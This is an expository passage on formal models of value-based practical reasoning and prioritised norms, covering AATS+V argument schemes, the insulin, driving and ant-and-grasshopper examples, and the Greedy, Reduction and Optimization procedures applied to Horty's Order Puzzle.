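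The scheme now has a precise form. In state q, agent i should do its part in joint action j because τ(q, j) = q′, some proposition p is false in q but true in q′, and δ(q, q′, v) = +. The critical questions can be expressed in the same model. An opponent who disputes the consequences claims that τ(q, j) ≠ q′. An opponent who points to a harmful side effect claims that δ(q, q′, w) = − for some other value w. A program can find the arguments for and against each available action by examining the transitions out of the current state.

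The definition of δ does not quite fit the Paris example. All four combinations of train and plane start in the state where both travellers are in Liverpool and end in the state where both are in Paris, so δ would have to give speed the same label in every case. Bench-Capon and Modgil allow a value to depend on an action that has intrinsic value. To express this formally, a designer would have to either add the joint action as an input to δ or define separate states for arriving by train and by plane.

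People may also label the same transition differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 version gives each agent its own set of values, and their *States, goals and values* (2016) extends the model to record disagreements about what fulfils a goal or promotes a value.

### Formulating the problem, settling the facts, choosing

Hal and Carla's case shows how the three stages work. In the **problem formulation** stage, the agent builds the AATS+V. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* describes each person by whether they have insulin, have money and are alive. It excludes states in which a dead person has insulin, which leaves six conditions for each person and 36 states for the pair. Hal's emergency can begin in four of these, depending on who has money. The values are life and freedom, labelled separately for Hal and Carla. Someone who runs out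 of money loses freedom. If Hal does nothing, he dies. If he takes the insulin, Carla survives only if she can buy more or he compensates her.

In the **epistemic** stage, the agent works out or assumes which state it is in and what the other agents will do. Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does.

In the **option selection** stage, the agent generates the arguments and objections and evaluates them with its ranking. Suppose that life ranks above freedom and that neither person's interests outrank the other's. A neutral observer who knew all the facts would reach these results:

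| Who has money | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | He cannot |
| Only Carla | Yes | He cannot |
| Only Hal | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Either choice is acceptable |

Hal doesn't have the observer's knowledge, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon count an action as justified only if the argument for it belongs to every preferred extension for every state the agent may be in. If Hal has money, he can be sure he is acting acceptably if he takes the insulin and pays for it. Of the five rankings they consider, only the selfish one, which puts Hal's freedom above Carla's life, would justify keeping the money whether or not Carla has any.

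If Hal has no money, he can't be sure of acting correctly, because taking the insulin is right if Carla can replace it and wrong if she can't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "morally excusable", because refusing when Carla has money would mean sacrificing his life for her lesser interest. But their model contains no probabilities, so the excuse is the same whether Carla is probably rich or probably destitute. Most people would judge Hal differently in those two cases.

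### Norms as the results of earlier thinking

Hal reasons directly from values, without consulting any norm. Doing this for every small decision, such as whether to borrow a pen, would be exhausting. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that it is a mistake to decide as soon as one recognises the general kind of situation, and also a mistake to examine every detail of even a familiar case before deciding. He thought wiser people think hard about the important cases and save their conclusions in a form general enough to use again. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that, on this view, serious moral reasoning produces norms rather than starting from them.

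Bench-Capon and Modgil object to machines that cannot break a rule, because a rule saves a conclusion drawn from earlier cases and can be wrong for a case that differs from them. If designers put bollards at a park entrance, they can use model checking, an automated search of the states in a model, to prove that no vehicle will get in. But the proof covers only the states in the model. If nobody included a heart attack beside the lake, the proof is still correct even though the bollards block the ambulance and the patient dies.

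Designers can instead leave the forbidden action possible and attach a penalty to it. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, point out that penalties discourage justified violations as well as unjustified ones. The authorities can waive a penalty, but only if they agree that the violation was justified. Often they don't, as Gandhi and Mandela found. Agents who do not expect enforcement may also break the norm without a good reason.

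Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that an agent must be able to work out what to do from the values a norm serves, without referring to the norm itself. Sometimes obeying a norm demotes the value it was meant to protect. If the park rule exists for the safety of people in the park, keeping the ambulance out defeats its purpose, since the patient is one of those people. In other cases, obeying a norm achieves its purpose but demotes a more important value. If the rule is there to keep the park quiet, the ambulance will spoil the quiet, but it should be admitted because life matters more. A machine that has only the rule cannot recognise either situation. With an AATS+V, it can compare complying and violating actions by their effects on the same values. It can then save the answer as an exception for next time, as Hare recommended.

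### A stationary obstacle in the road

Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate norm violation with the British rule that drivers keep to the left. Drivers break it on almost every journey, to pass parked cars or overtake cyclists. The law may well contain exceptions for some of these cases, but Bench-Capon and Modgil count every departure from the main rule as a violation, because no list of exceptions will be complete.

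They describe a state with four digits:

- The first digit is 0 if the road ahead is clear, 1 if there is a slow-moving obstruction and 2 if there is a stationary one.
- The second is 0 if no vehicle is coming the other way, 1 if one is coming and can stop safely, and 2 if it cannot.
- The third is 0 if the agent's own car can stop safely and 1 if it cannot.
- The fourth is 0 if there has been no collision. Otherwise it is 1, with a note of what hit what.

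State 2100 therefore has a stationary obstacle, an oncoming car, room for both cars to stop, and no collision so far. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The values are the progress and safety of each car and the safety of pedestrians. The main effects are:

| Agent's car | Oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | Does anything | Agent's progress and safety, because it hits the obstacle |
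| Stops | Does anything | Agent's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows | Progress and safety of both cars, because they collide head-on |
| Changes lane | Stops | Oncoming car's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | Oncoming car's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

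In the first two rows, pedestrians are also at risk if the oncoming car mounts the pavement.

Fifteen of the joint actions comply with the rule, but all of them demote at least the agent's progress, one of the values the rule was meant to promote. This gives the agent a reason to consider breaking the rule. Changing lane keeps the agent's car moving, but it turns out well only if the oncoming driver stops. Mounting the pavement doesn't depend on the other driver, but it endangers pedestrians. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect that most drivers would stop. A driver who cared enough about progress to risk a crash would change lane instead.

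A small framework shows how the ranking affects this choice. Argument L is that the agent should change lane to make progress. Argument H attacks L because a head-on collision would demote safety. Argument Y is a factual claim that the oncoming driver will stop, and it attacks H. Argument N is that the driver will not stop, and Y and N attack each other. If progress ranks above safety, H's attack on L fails. L then belongs to both preferred extensions, {L, Y} and {L, H, N}, so the agent changes lane whatever it believes about the other driver. If safety ranks above progress, the preferred extensions are {L, Y} and {H, N}. Under the rule that Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied to Hal, the agent then cannot justify changing lane until it settles whether the other driver will stop.

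If no car is coming, the state is 2000. Stopping demotes progress, and mounting the pavement may demote pedestrians' safety, but changing lane demotes nothing. Changing lane is therefore the best option however people rank these values, even though it breaks the rule. The values determine both whether to break the rule and how to break it.

When a car is coming, the table suggests another reason for caution besides the recklessness of changing lane. Even if the oncoming driver is certain to stop, changing lane only moves the delay from one car to the other. An agent that gives both drivers' progress equal weight has no reason to prefer changing lane to stopping.

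### The ant and the grasshopper

The driving example starts from a given list of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil show how much depends on the list by modelling the Aesop fable in which an ant stores food all summer while a grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves.

Suppose first that the only values are each insect's life and pleasure. If the ant refuses to share its food, it keeps the surplus for a feast but demotes the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept a principle from earlier work that nobody should rank a lesser value of their own above someone else's more important value, so the ant should share.

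We can add justice as a value that refusing to give food promotes, because the grasshopper chose not to work and is trying to live off someone who did. If justice outranks the grasshopper's life, the values support a norm against giving food. Refusal then enforces this society's norm against playing. Bench-Capon and Modgil defend the ranking by citing simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both those who broke them and those who failed to punish.

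The parable of the Prodigal Son has the same structure, but the father welcomes his destitute son home and feeds him. This suggests adding mercy as a value and ranking it above justice. Since the son repents, Bench-Capon and Modgil propose an obligation to meet only the first request. The agent can apply that norm only if its description of the state records past violations. Alternatively, if the ant enjoyed the singing, the food is payment for a service, and justice requires the ant to hand it over.

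The insects do the same things in all these versions, so the labels alone reverse the verdict. This helps explain why societies have different norms, but it also lets a designer justify almost any norm by adding a suitable value. The safeguard comes in the problem formulation stage, where an opponent can question whether letting someone starve promotes justice. Bench-Capon and Modgil call the society that refuses food "rather puritan", and imagine its thinkers complaining that deviation is effectively punishable by death.

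### Can other people predict it?

One worry about machines that may break norms is that nobody else will know what they will do. A rule about which side of the road to use is valuable mainly because everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

Part of the reply is that the machine doesn't have a free choice. Bench-Capon and Modgil want designers to supply a ranking of values that the surrounding society finds acceptable. Given the same ranking, state graph and beliefs, a program will produce the same arguments, so engineers can test it on as many cases as they like before they deploy it. A machine that can only obey norms is more predictable, but it will leave the patient in the park.

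This is more reassuring for an engineer than for a cyclist, who can see the car but not its ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that some diversity of rankings may be welcome, since giving every agent the same one would impose the designer's morality on all of them. That diversity would make the cyclist's position worse. They also don't specify what should prompt an agent to stop relying on a norm and start thinking about values. If it thinks about values every time, it is like Hare's man who examines every detail. If it waits for a sign that the situation is exceptional, someone has to define that sign in advance, which is difficult for situations nobody foresaw.

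Legislators face a similar choice between rules and discretion, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare possible laws for Hal's situation. One law would permit him to take the insulin but oblige him to pay if he can. It leads to a desirable outcome from all four starting points, but it favours Carla when both have money. Leaving both decisions to Hal is more even-handed but works only if he isn't selfish. They call choosing between them a political decision that depends on how far the legislature trusts the people involved. The same seems true of machines, and it would be reasonable to start with less discretion and extend it as evidence about their choices builds up.

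### Single steps and whole plans

Most drivers would stop, let the oncoming car pass, and then change lane, but the driving table leaves this plan out. After the first step the state is 2000, where changing lane harms nobody. The whole plan delays the agent briefly and puts nobody at risk. A comparison of single joint actions cannot represent this advantage, because it records only that stopping demotes progress.

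Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking the Long View*, accept that their original scheme considers only the next state, and they add arguments about what may follow. One kind supports an action that makes it possible to promote a value on the next move, and another opposes an action that risks demoting a value on that move. In the fable, the ant can now argue for working, which is unpleasant but makes a winter feast possible. The grasshopper has a reason not to play, because playing may lead to her death later.

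Another approach is to argue about complete plans. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, define a problem by a set of facts that can change, an initial state, and sets of actions, goals and norms. Actions take time. A goal specifies conditions that must hold throughout a certain period. A norm specifies which action triggers it, which action it then requires or forbids, and for how long.

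In their example, a software agent advises a team after an earthquake. One goal is to run a hospital, with medics, water and medicines available from time 5 to time 8. The other is to secure a camp and build a shelter by time 15. There are three norms:

- Do not build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks.
- After detecting contaminated water, stop distributing water for 2 units.
- Do not stop distributing water within 3 units of building a shelter.

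Whether the last two norms conflict depends on timing. Suppose the team finishes a shelter at time 10, so it must not stop the water until after time 13. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the contamination norm gives the team 2 time units from detection to stop the water. If the team detects contamination at time 11, it has to stop the water by 13, so every plan from there breaks one norm or the other. If it detects contamination at time 12, it can obey both norms by stopping the water at 14. A method that only checked whether the norms require incompatible actions would miss this difference. The contamination norm can also conflict with a goal, because the hospital needs water.

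Shams and colleagues let their agent violate norms, so different ways of resolving a conflict produce different plans. Earlier planners, they say, try to remove all conflicts between norms and fail if they cannot. Their agent treats the goals a plan achieves and the norms the plan obeys as arguments, and conflicts as attacks, to identify justified plans and choose among them. Shams and colleagues prefer arguments to numerical scores because people on the team may need to know why the agent recommended a plan. Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* combines the two approaches by using an AATS to turn goals and obligations into preferences over whole sequences of actions.

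Arguing about plans answers the objection, but Shams and colleagues' definition of a problem has no counterpart to V and δ. Their agent can recognise that two plans violate different norms, but the definition leaves out the purposes of those norms, which Bench-Capon and Modgil's case for violation depends on. A machine that needs to argue about plans and also justify violations in this way would have to label the transitions in its plans with values, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

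### What will the other driver do?

Shams and colleagues also assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. This assumption fails on a road, where the result depends on what other people do. The AATS+V represents this dependence through joint actions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon's seventeenth critical question is whether the other agents will do their part. The formalism can express the uncertainty but doesn't resolve it.

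Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest two ways to proceed. The first is to argue about what others will do, for example that there will be no pedestrians at this time of night. They say that someone who changes lane in front of an oncoming car assumes the other driver is less reckless, and that this assumption is normally acceptable. It may be acceptable for one impatient human among many patient ones, but two copies of the same program can't each be less reckless than the other. If both cars rank progress first and each expects the other to give way, one changes lane, the other continues, and they collide head-on.

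Their second suggestion is to calculate expected values, weighting each outcome by its probability. This would distinguish a car 20 metres away from one barely visible on the horizon, but it requires more than a ranking of values. "Safety above progress" doesn't specify how much progress would justify a one-in-a-million risk of a collision. Taken strictly, it implies that no amount would, so the car would never drive. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention proposals to measure how far an action promotes a value, but think these need more work before researchers can agree on the best approach. Until then, a designer who wants the machine to handle risk sensibly has to supply numbers as well as a ranking, and people can dispute both.

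## How do ranked conditional norms yield obligations?

A designer needs less information to write ranked norms than to label a whole state graph with values, because each norm has only a condition, an obligation and a rank. But the designer also has to choose a procedure for applying the norms, and reasonable procedures can yield different obligations even with only three norms.

### Norms as pairs

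David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents a conditional norm as an ordered pair (a, x), where the output x is obligatory when the input a holds. For example, "If it is winter, turn on the heating" becomes (winter, heating on). A set of such pairs converts facts into obligations.

The obligations that conditional norms yield need not include the facts used to derive them. Older rule-based formalisms, such as default logic and logic programming, include their input in their output. This makes sense for beliefs, because someone who draws conclusions from the belief that it is winter still holds that belief. It would be absurd for obligations. If someone collapses in the park, the gate ought to let the ambulance in, but it doesn't follow that the person ought to have collapsed.

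Input/output logic is a family of logics because researchers have criticised most patterns of inference about obligations. One disputed pattern is deontic detachment, which derives obligations from other obligations as well as from facts. Suppose you ought to turn on the heating, and a norm requires an open window whenever the heating is on. It then follows by deontic detachment that you ought to open the window, even if the heating is still off. In *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) accept that this inference seems right in some cases and wrong in others, and they compare three procedures that all chain norms in this way.

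Their setting is a hierarchical abstract normative system, a tuple ⟨L, N, C, r⟩:

- L is a set of literals, which are atomic statements and their negations, together with ⊤, a statement that is always true.
- N is a finite set of regulative norms, each a pair (a, x) of members of L.
- C, the context, is a set of literals that contains ⊤ and never contains both a statement and its negation.
- r gives each norm a natural number as its rank, and a higher number means a higher priority.

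The system is totally ordered if no two norms have the same rank. Negation is the only logical connective, so a condition such as "an ambulance answering a call" must be a single statement. This restriction makes the system easy to draw as a graph, with literals as nodes and norms as arrows. The machine detaches obligations by following arrows from the context, and a conflict arises when the arrows reach both a statement and its negation. Liao and colleagues leave out permissions, which would complicate the procedures considerably.

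### The Order Puzzle

The philosopher John Horty devised the standard test case in *Defaults with Priorities* (2007). Corporal O'Reilly has three superior officers. The Captain orders the heating on during the winter. The Major orders the window shut during the winter. The Colonel orders the window open whenever the heating is on.

Write w for "it is winter", h for "the heating is on" and o for "the window is open". The context is {w, ⊤}, and the officers' military ranks determine the ranks of the norms:

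| Norm | Issued by | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (w, h) | Captain | 1 |
| (w, ¬o) | Major | 2 |
| (h, o) | Colonel | 3 |

Following every arrow from w leads to h, o and ¬o, so O'Reilly cannot obey all three orders. He can obey any two.

### Greedy, Reduction and Optimization

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm available. A norm is applicable when its condition is in the context or follows from norms already applied, and when its obligation contradicts neither. (As printed, the definition excludes a norm only if its obligation and the opposite are both already present, but the worked example uses the stricter condition.) For O'Reilly, the steps are:

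1. It is winter, so the Captain's and the Major's orders are applicable. The Colonel's is not, because nothing yet requires the heating to be on. The Major outranks the Captain, so Greedy adds ¬o.
2. The Captain's order is now the only applicable one, so Greedy adds h.
3. The obligation to turn on the heating now meets the Colonel's condition, but o would contradict ¬o, so the procedure stops.

The result is {h, ¬o}, meaning that the heating is on and the window is shut. Greedy uses rank to decide which norm to apply next, and the Colonel's order comes up too late to change the result. Greedy comes from the prioritised default logic that Gerhard Brewka published in 1994, a system for deciding which default rules to apply first.

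Reduction starts with a guess X at the final set of obligations. It keeps every norm whose condition is in the context or in X, deletes their conditions, and runs Greedy on what remains. If Greedy returns X, then X is an extension.

Any guess that contains h triggers all three norms, which become unconditional requirements for h (rank 1), ¬o (rank 2) and o (rank 3). Greedy adds o, rejects ¬o and adds h, producing {h, o}. A guess without h triggers only the Captain's and the Major's orders and produces {h, ¬o}, which contains h and so cannot match the guess. The only extension is therefore {h, o}, in which the heating is on and the window is open.

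The idea comes from Brewka and Thomas Eiter's 1999 work on logic programs. They argued that when a program draws a conclusion by default, it should use that conclusion globally to decide which rules apply, and then respect the priorities. Without the priorities, their version of the puzzle has two candidate answers, one with the window open and one with it shut. The priorities select the open window, because the Colonel's order applies in both answers and outranks the Major's.

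Horty's own procedure gives the same answer. He considers a set of rules that an agent might adopt. A rule is triggered if the facts and the set's conclusions meet its condition, conflicted if they contradict its conclusion, and defeated if a higher-ranked triggered rule supports the opposite conclusion. The set is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. The Captain's and Colonel's orders form a stable set. The Captain's and Major's orders do not, because together they trigger the Colonel's order, which defeats the Major's.

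Optimization goes through the norms from the highest rank to the lowest and keeps each one if the obligations that follow from it and the norms already kept are consistent with one another and with the context. It keeps the Colonel's order, which yields no obligation unless heating is required. It keeps the Major's order, which yields ¬o. It rejects the Captain's order because that order would yield h, and h would yield o through the Colonel's order, contradicting ¬o. The result is {¬o}, so the window must be shut and there is no obligation about the heating.

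This procedure is based on Jörg Hansen's work on prioritised conditional imperatives. Hansen looked for the set of commands that an agent can obey together while committing the least serious violations. The Colonel's order counts as obeyed as long as the heating stays off.

| Procedure | Obligations | Order O'Reilly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heating on, window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
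| Optimization | Window shut (heating left off) | The Captain's |

The three procedures agree more often than the puzzle suggests, in four of the six possible rankings of the officers. If the Major ranks lowest, all three require the heating on and the window open. If the Colonel ranks lowest, all three require the heating on and the window shut. They disagree only if the Captain ranks lowest, when obeying the Captain's order creates a conflict between the two higher-ranked orders.

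The three procedures also agree once O'Reilly has turned on the heating. The context is then {w, h, ⊤}, so the Colonel's order applies from the start and they all require him to open the window. This is awkward for Greedy, which first requires him to turn on the heating and keep the window shut, but then requires him to open the window as soon as the heating is on.

How a designer writes down an order also affects the resulting obligations. Someone might take the Colonel to also mean that the heating should be off whenever the window is shut. Liao and colleagues exclude such interpretations and use only the norms as given. But if a designer added this one as the norm (¬o, ¬h) with the highest rank, Greedy and Optimization would both require the heating off and the window shut, while Reduction would have two extensions, {h, o} and {¬h, ¬o}.

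### Cases for and against each procedure

Hansen's example is a more persuasive case for Optimization than O'Reilly's. You are going to a party. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend asks you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink with him if you go. If your mother ranks highest and the acquaintance lowest, the norms have the same structure and ranks as O'Reilly's. Under Greedy, you ought to drink and drive. Under Reduction, you ought to drink and leave your friend without a driver, for the sake of someone you hardly know. Under Optimization, you ought to drive and have no obligation to drink.

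But Optimization can reject an order that nobody opposes. Suppose that the Captain orders O'Reilly to stand guard (rank 1), the Major orders guards to carry a rifle (rank 2), and the Colonel forbids guards to carry one (rank 3). Greedy and Reduction both conclude that he should stand guard without a rifle. Optimization keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders, since neither requires anything of a man who isn't on guard. It then rejects the Captain's order because adding it would bring the other two into conflict. This leaves O'Reilly with no obligations, even though the Colonel's higher rank would have settled the conflict about the rifle.

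Reduction has a different weakness, which is that its guesses can support themselves. Suppose that a report is ready, and that a company has four norms about it:

- A clerk orders its publication (rank 1).
- A manager forbids publication (rank 2).
- The director orders that if the company publishes the report, it must notify the press (rank 3).
- The chief executive orders that if it notifies the press, it must publish the report (rank 4).

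If the guess is that the company must publish and notify, the chief executive's order applies and overrides the manager's. If the guess is that it must not publish, the chief executive's order does not apply, and the manager's order overrides the clerk's. Both guesses are extensions, even though no two norms share a rank. Greedy and Optimization yield only the ban on publication.

Reduction, as Liao and colleagues define it, can produce obligations that the context does not support. Suppose the only norms are "if you carry an umbrella, wear a coat" and "if you wear a coat, carry an umbrella". Guessing that you must do both triggers both norms, which then yield the same two obligations, even if nothing in the context requires either. Brewka and Eiter avoid this because they choose among sets of conclusions that already exclude such circular support, and Horty also requires that the facts ultimately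 support every rule in the set. Reduction's definition needs a similar requirement that a path of norms lead from the context to every obligation.

### Ranking arguments by their links

In this setting an argument is a path of norms that starts from the context. O'Reilly's case has four:

- A₀: it is winter.
- A₁: it is winter, so turn on the heating.
- A₂: it is winter, so turn on the heating, so open the window.
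- A₃: it is winter, so keep the window shut.

A₂ and A₃ attack each other. To settle which attack succeeds, the designer needs a rule that derives an argument's strength from the ranks of its norms.

Under the weakest-link principle, an argument's strength is the rank of its lowest-ranked norm. The philosopher John Pollock adopted the principle in his 1995 work on defeasible reasoning. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Thomas Reid in 1786. A₂ has strength 1, the rank of the Captain's order, and A₃ has strength 2, so A₃ defeats A₂. The acceptable arguments are A₀, A₁ and A₃, and their conclusions about what O'Reilly ought to do are {h, ¬o}, the same as Greedy's.

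Under the last-link principle, an argument's strength is the rank of its final norm. A₂ now has strength 3, the rank of the Colonel's order, so it defeats A₃. The conclusions are {h, o}, the same as Reduction's.

The simple version of weakest link fails when two arguments share their weakest norm. In the rifle example, the arguments for and against the rifle both depend on the Captain's order to stand guard, so both have strength 1 and they defeat each other. Greedy does not have this problem. The solution is to ignore shared norms and compare only the rest, which here are the Colonel's order (rank 3) and the Major's (rank 2). Pardo and colleagues call this version disjoint weakest link, and Liao and colleagues use it.

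Unlike a path, an argument may have more than one last defeasible rule, because a rule can have several conditions, each with its own supporting argument. Modgil and Prakken's *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) therefore defines both principles as comparisons between sets of rules, which can be made in two ways. Under the elitist method, a set is inferior if one of its rules ranks below every rule in the other set. Under the democratic method, it is inferior if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other set.

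Even disjoint weakest link does not always match Brewka's logic once arguments can combine default rules with ordinary deduction, as an example in *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) shows. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, 2016) solves this problem by first reordering the rules according to when Greedy could apply them. For O'Reilly the new order is Major, Captain, Colonel. The Colonel's order comes last because its condition depends on the Captain's. Young and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the arguments then have exactly one extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable, and that its conclusions match Brewka's. Cautious and bold reasoners therefore agree, as they did for an audience that had ranked all its values.

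### Why the results match

Liao and colleagues prove that in every totally ordered system, weakest link reproduces Greedy under stable semantics. They first show that there is only one stable extension. When two arguments conflict, the one containing the lowest-ranked norm that they do not share is defeated. This comparison can't form a cycle, so the defeats can't either, and a finite framework without cycles has exactly one stable extension.

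It remains to show that the arguments built from Greedy's conclusions form that extension. Suppose no argument in this set defeats a particular argument outside it. Starting from the context, the outside argument must reach a first step that Greedy rejected. Greedy rejects an obligation only when it contradicts something already established, so the set contains at least one argument for the opposite. Since no such argument defeats the outside one, each must contain a norm that ranks below every unshared norm in the outside argument. But when Greedy first applied one of these low-ranking norms, a higher-ranking norm from the outside argument was also applicable. This is impossible because Greedy always applies the highest-ranking applicable norm, so some argument in the set must defeat the outside one.

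The proof for Reduction and last link is more direct. Suppose a guess is an extension. If it satisfies a norm's condition but omits that norm's obligation, a higher-ranked norm whose condition is also satisfied must support the opposite. Under the last-link principle, an argument that ends with the higher-ranked norm defeats one that ends with the lower-ranked norm, so every argument outside the set is defeated at the first step the guess rejects. The same reasoning in reverse turns any stable extension into a successful guess. Both directions require a path from the context to each obligation, so the umbrella and the coat are an exception to the theorem as Liao and colleagues state it.

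The connection with argumentation also explains how Reduction can give no answer. Liao and colleagues describe six norms that form three chains of two. The last step of each chain defeats the first step of the next, with the third chain leading back to the first. Like a single argument that attacks itself, this ring has no stable extension. Greedy still produces an answer because it applies one norm at a time and never has to check a guess.

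Optimization matches neither principle. Under weakest link, A₃ defeats A₂ but not A₁, so O'Reilly ought to turn on the heating. To remove that obligation, Liao and colleagues add defeats. When one argument defeats another, it also defeats the part of the defeated argument that ends with its weakest norm, and everything built on that part. A₂'s weakest norm is the Captain's, so A₃ now defeats A₁ as well, leaving only {¬o}. If the defeating argument also depends on that weakest norm, as in the rifle example, an extra argument with no content defeats every argument built on the norm.

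Liao and colleagues claim that this construction reproduces Optimization for every totally ordered system, but it seems to reject too much when two routes lead to the same obligation. Take the context {a, ⊤} and the norms (d, b) with rank 5, (a, b) with rank 4, (a, ¬c) with rank 3, (b, c) with rank 2 and (a, d) with rank 1. Optimization rejects only (b, c) and yields {b, ¬c, d}. But the long path from a through d and b to c has (a, d) as its weakest norm. The argument for ¬c defeats this path, so the added defeats also remove the argument for d, leaving {b, ¬c}. The proof assumes that arguments with consistent conclusions do not defeat one another, but the added defeats make this assumption false.

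### Ties and missing comparisons

Real authorities often have equal ranks or no agreed ranking. Suppose one sergeant orders O'Reilly to guard the front gate and another orders him to guard the back gate, and both orders have rank 1. A lieutenant has issued two orders of rank 2: anyone guarding the front must not guard the back, and anyone guarding the back must not guard the front.

Greedy must start with one sergeant's order. Whichever it chooses, the lieutenant's corresponding order then rules out the other sergeant's order, so there are two extensions, each with one gate guarded. Weakest link allows a third, in which O'Reilly ought to guard both. The argument "guard the front, so do not guard the back" is only as strong as its first step, so it and the other sergeant's order are equally strong and defeat each other. Both sergeants' orders can therefore be accepted together and defeat both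 prohibitions, even though the lieutenant outranks the sergeants. Liao and colleagues use an example of this form to show that their result for Greedy requires a total order, and they leave the general case open.

One approach, used in Brewka's logic, is to fill in the missing comparisons in every possible way and run the procedure on each resulting total order. Suppose the Major and the Colonel belong to different services, so that neither outranks the other, though both outrank the Captain. Greedy and Optimization give the same results as before, whichever of the two is ranked higher. Reduction requires an open window if the Colonel outranks the Major and a shut one if the Major outranks the Colonel, so it has two extensions. The number of possible orders also grows very quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten norms with no ranking.

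Young and colleagues instead build a single, incomplete ranking of arguments. Their algorithm goes through every order in which Greedy could choose the rules and keeps only the comparisons that all these orders share. They prove a version of their matching result for incomplete rankings, but have only a partial result on whether the conclusions meet the usual rationality requirements, such as consistency.

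To handle ties better, Chen, Pardo Ventura and van der Torre proposed an attack relation called lookahead weakest link in 2023, and described it as the closest approximation to Greedy. In 2025, Pardo and colleagues dropped it because an extension could contain an argument without all the steps it depends on. Their replacement derives the attacks from Greedy's own results. Every Greedy extension is then a stable extension of the arguments, but there may also be stable extensions that Greedy does not produce.

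One of the axioms Dung later proposed for attack relations, context independence, requires that whether one argument attacks another depend only on those two arguments and the ranks of their rules. Pardo and colleagues prove that no attack relation matching Brewka's logic can satisfy this axiom when ranks may be tied. If a resident asks the machine why one argument beat another, showing her the two arguments may therefore not be enough, because a norm that appears in neither could have changed the result.

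### Is one of the procedures correct?

Liao and colleagues decline to call any of the three procedures the "right" logic. They think designers should learn how each behaves and choose the one that suits the application. Speed is one consideration. They report that computing Reduction and Optimization through stable extensions can be slow in a large system, while Greedy is efficient. The extra work seems avoidable for Optimization, because its definition requires only one pass through the norms.

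Other researchers think some answers are better than others. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor consider last link the right principle for legal reasoning, whereas Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol use weakest link to handle inconsistent information. Pardo and colleagues read Dung's axioms as a defence of last link. These views can be compatible if the right principle depends on the subject matter. Weakest link suits reasoning from evidence, since a conclusion drawn from shaky evidence remains shaky however good the later steps are. But an officer may have full authority over windows even if a junior officer gave the order that made the window matter, so last link may suit orders better.

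Pardo and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement is about what a rank means. On the prescriptive reading, a rank gives the order in which to apply the rules, which leads to Greedy. On the descriptive reading, it indicates how desirable it is to apply each rule. They associate this reading with last link, because applying rules with ranks 1 and 3 is better than applying rules with ranks 1 and 2. If so, a designer could settle the matter by asking the officers which reading they meant.

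That would rule out Greedy in some cases, but it wouldn't decide between Reduction and Optimization. O'Reilly can also comply with the orders ranked 2 and 3 by leaving the heating off, which looks best if ranks measure desirability. Whether it is best depends on whether he may satisfy the Colonel's order by preventing its condition from arising. Your mother would be delighted if you satisfied her order by not drinking. But suppose that a clinic has to admit anyone who arrives injured (rank 1), save its last dose of a drug (rank 2), and give the drug to any injured person it admits (rank 3). Optimization preserves the two higher-ranked norms by dropping the obligation to admit the patient. Reduction requires the clinic to admit her and give her the drug, which is surely what the norms were meant to achieve.

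Greedy looks best in a third example with the same ranks. Pardo and colleagues mention a professor who snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave lose access, and professors keep access. If these rules have ranks 1, 3 and 2 respectively, the professor keeps access under Greedy but loses it under Reduction and last link. Someone who doubts that snoring is misbehaviour will prefer Greedy's answer.

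The party, clinic and library examples have essentially the same graph and the same ranks, so no procedure that uses only these can distinguish them. A defender of a single correct procedure could reply that the formal language needs to express more. It could separate constitutive norms, such as "Snoring counts as misbehaviour", from regulative norms, which include all the norms in the clinic example, and it could mark which conditions an agent may avoid. This seems right, but someone would have to decide how to mark each norm, and in the clinic example that decision determines whether the patient gets in.

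In a system that uses only ranks, choosing a procedure is therefore partly a normative decision, because the procedure determines whose order O'Reilly breaks even when everyone agrees on the orders and their ranks. A designer who cannot justify one procedure for every case could run all three and refer the case to a person when their results differ.

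## How are exceptions, permissions and violated duties represented?

Greedy, Reduction and Optimization all determine which obligations remain when norms conflict, and they discard the norms that are overridden. In everyday life, the reason someone did not do what a norm required also affects what they owe other people afterwards.

### Exceptions, outweighed duties and broken duties

Suppose a library fines readers who return books late, but a notice extends every loan over the Christmas closure. A reader who returns a book in January has used an exception. The usual deadline did not apply to her, so she owes no fine or explanation.

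The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes someone who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch but has to rush a choking child to hospital. The promise still applied, but the child's need outweighed it. Missing lunch was right, though most people would ring the friend later to explain. A driver who breaks a traffic rule to serve the values behind it is in a similar position.

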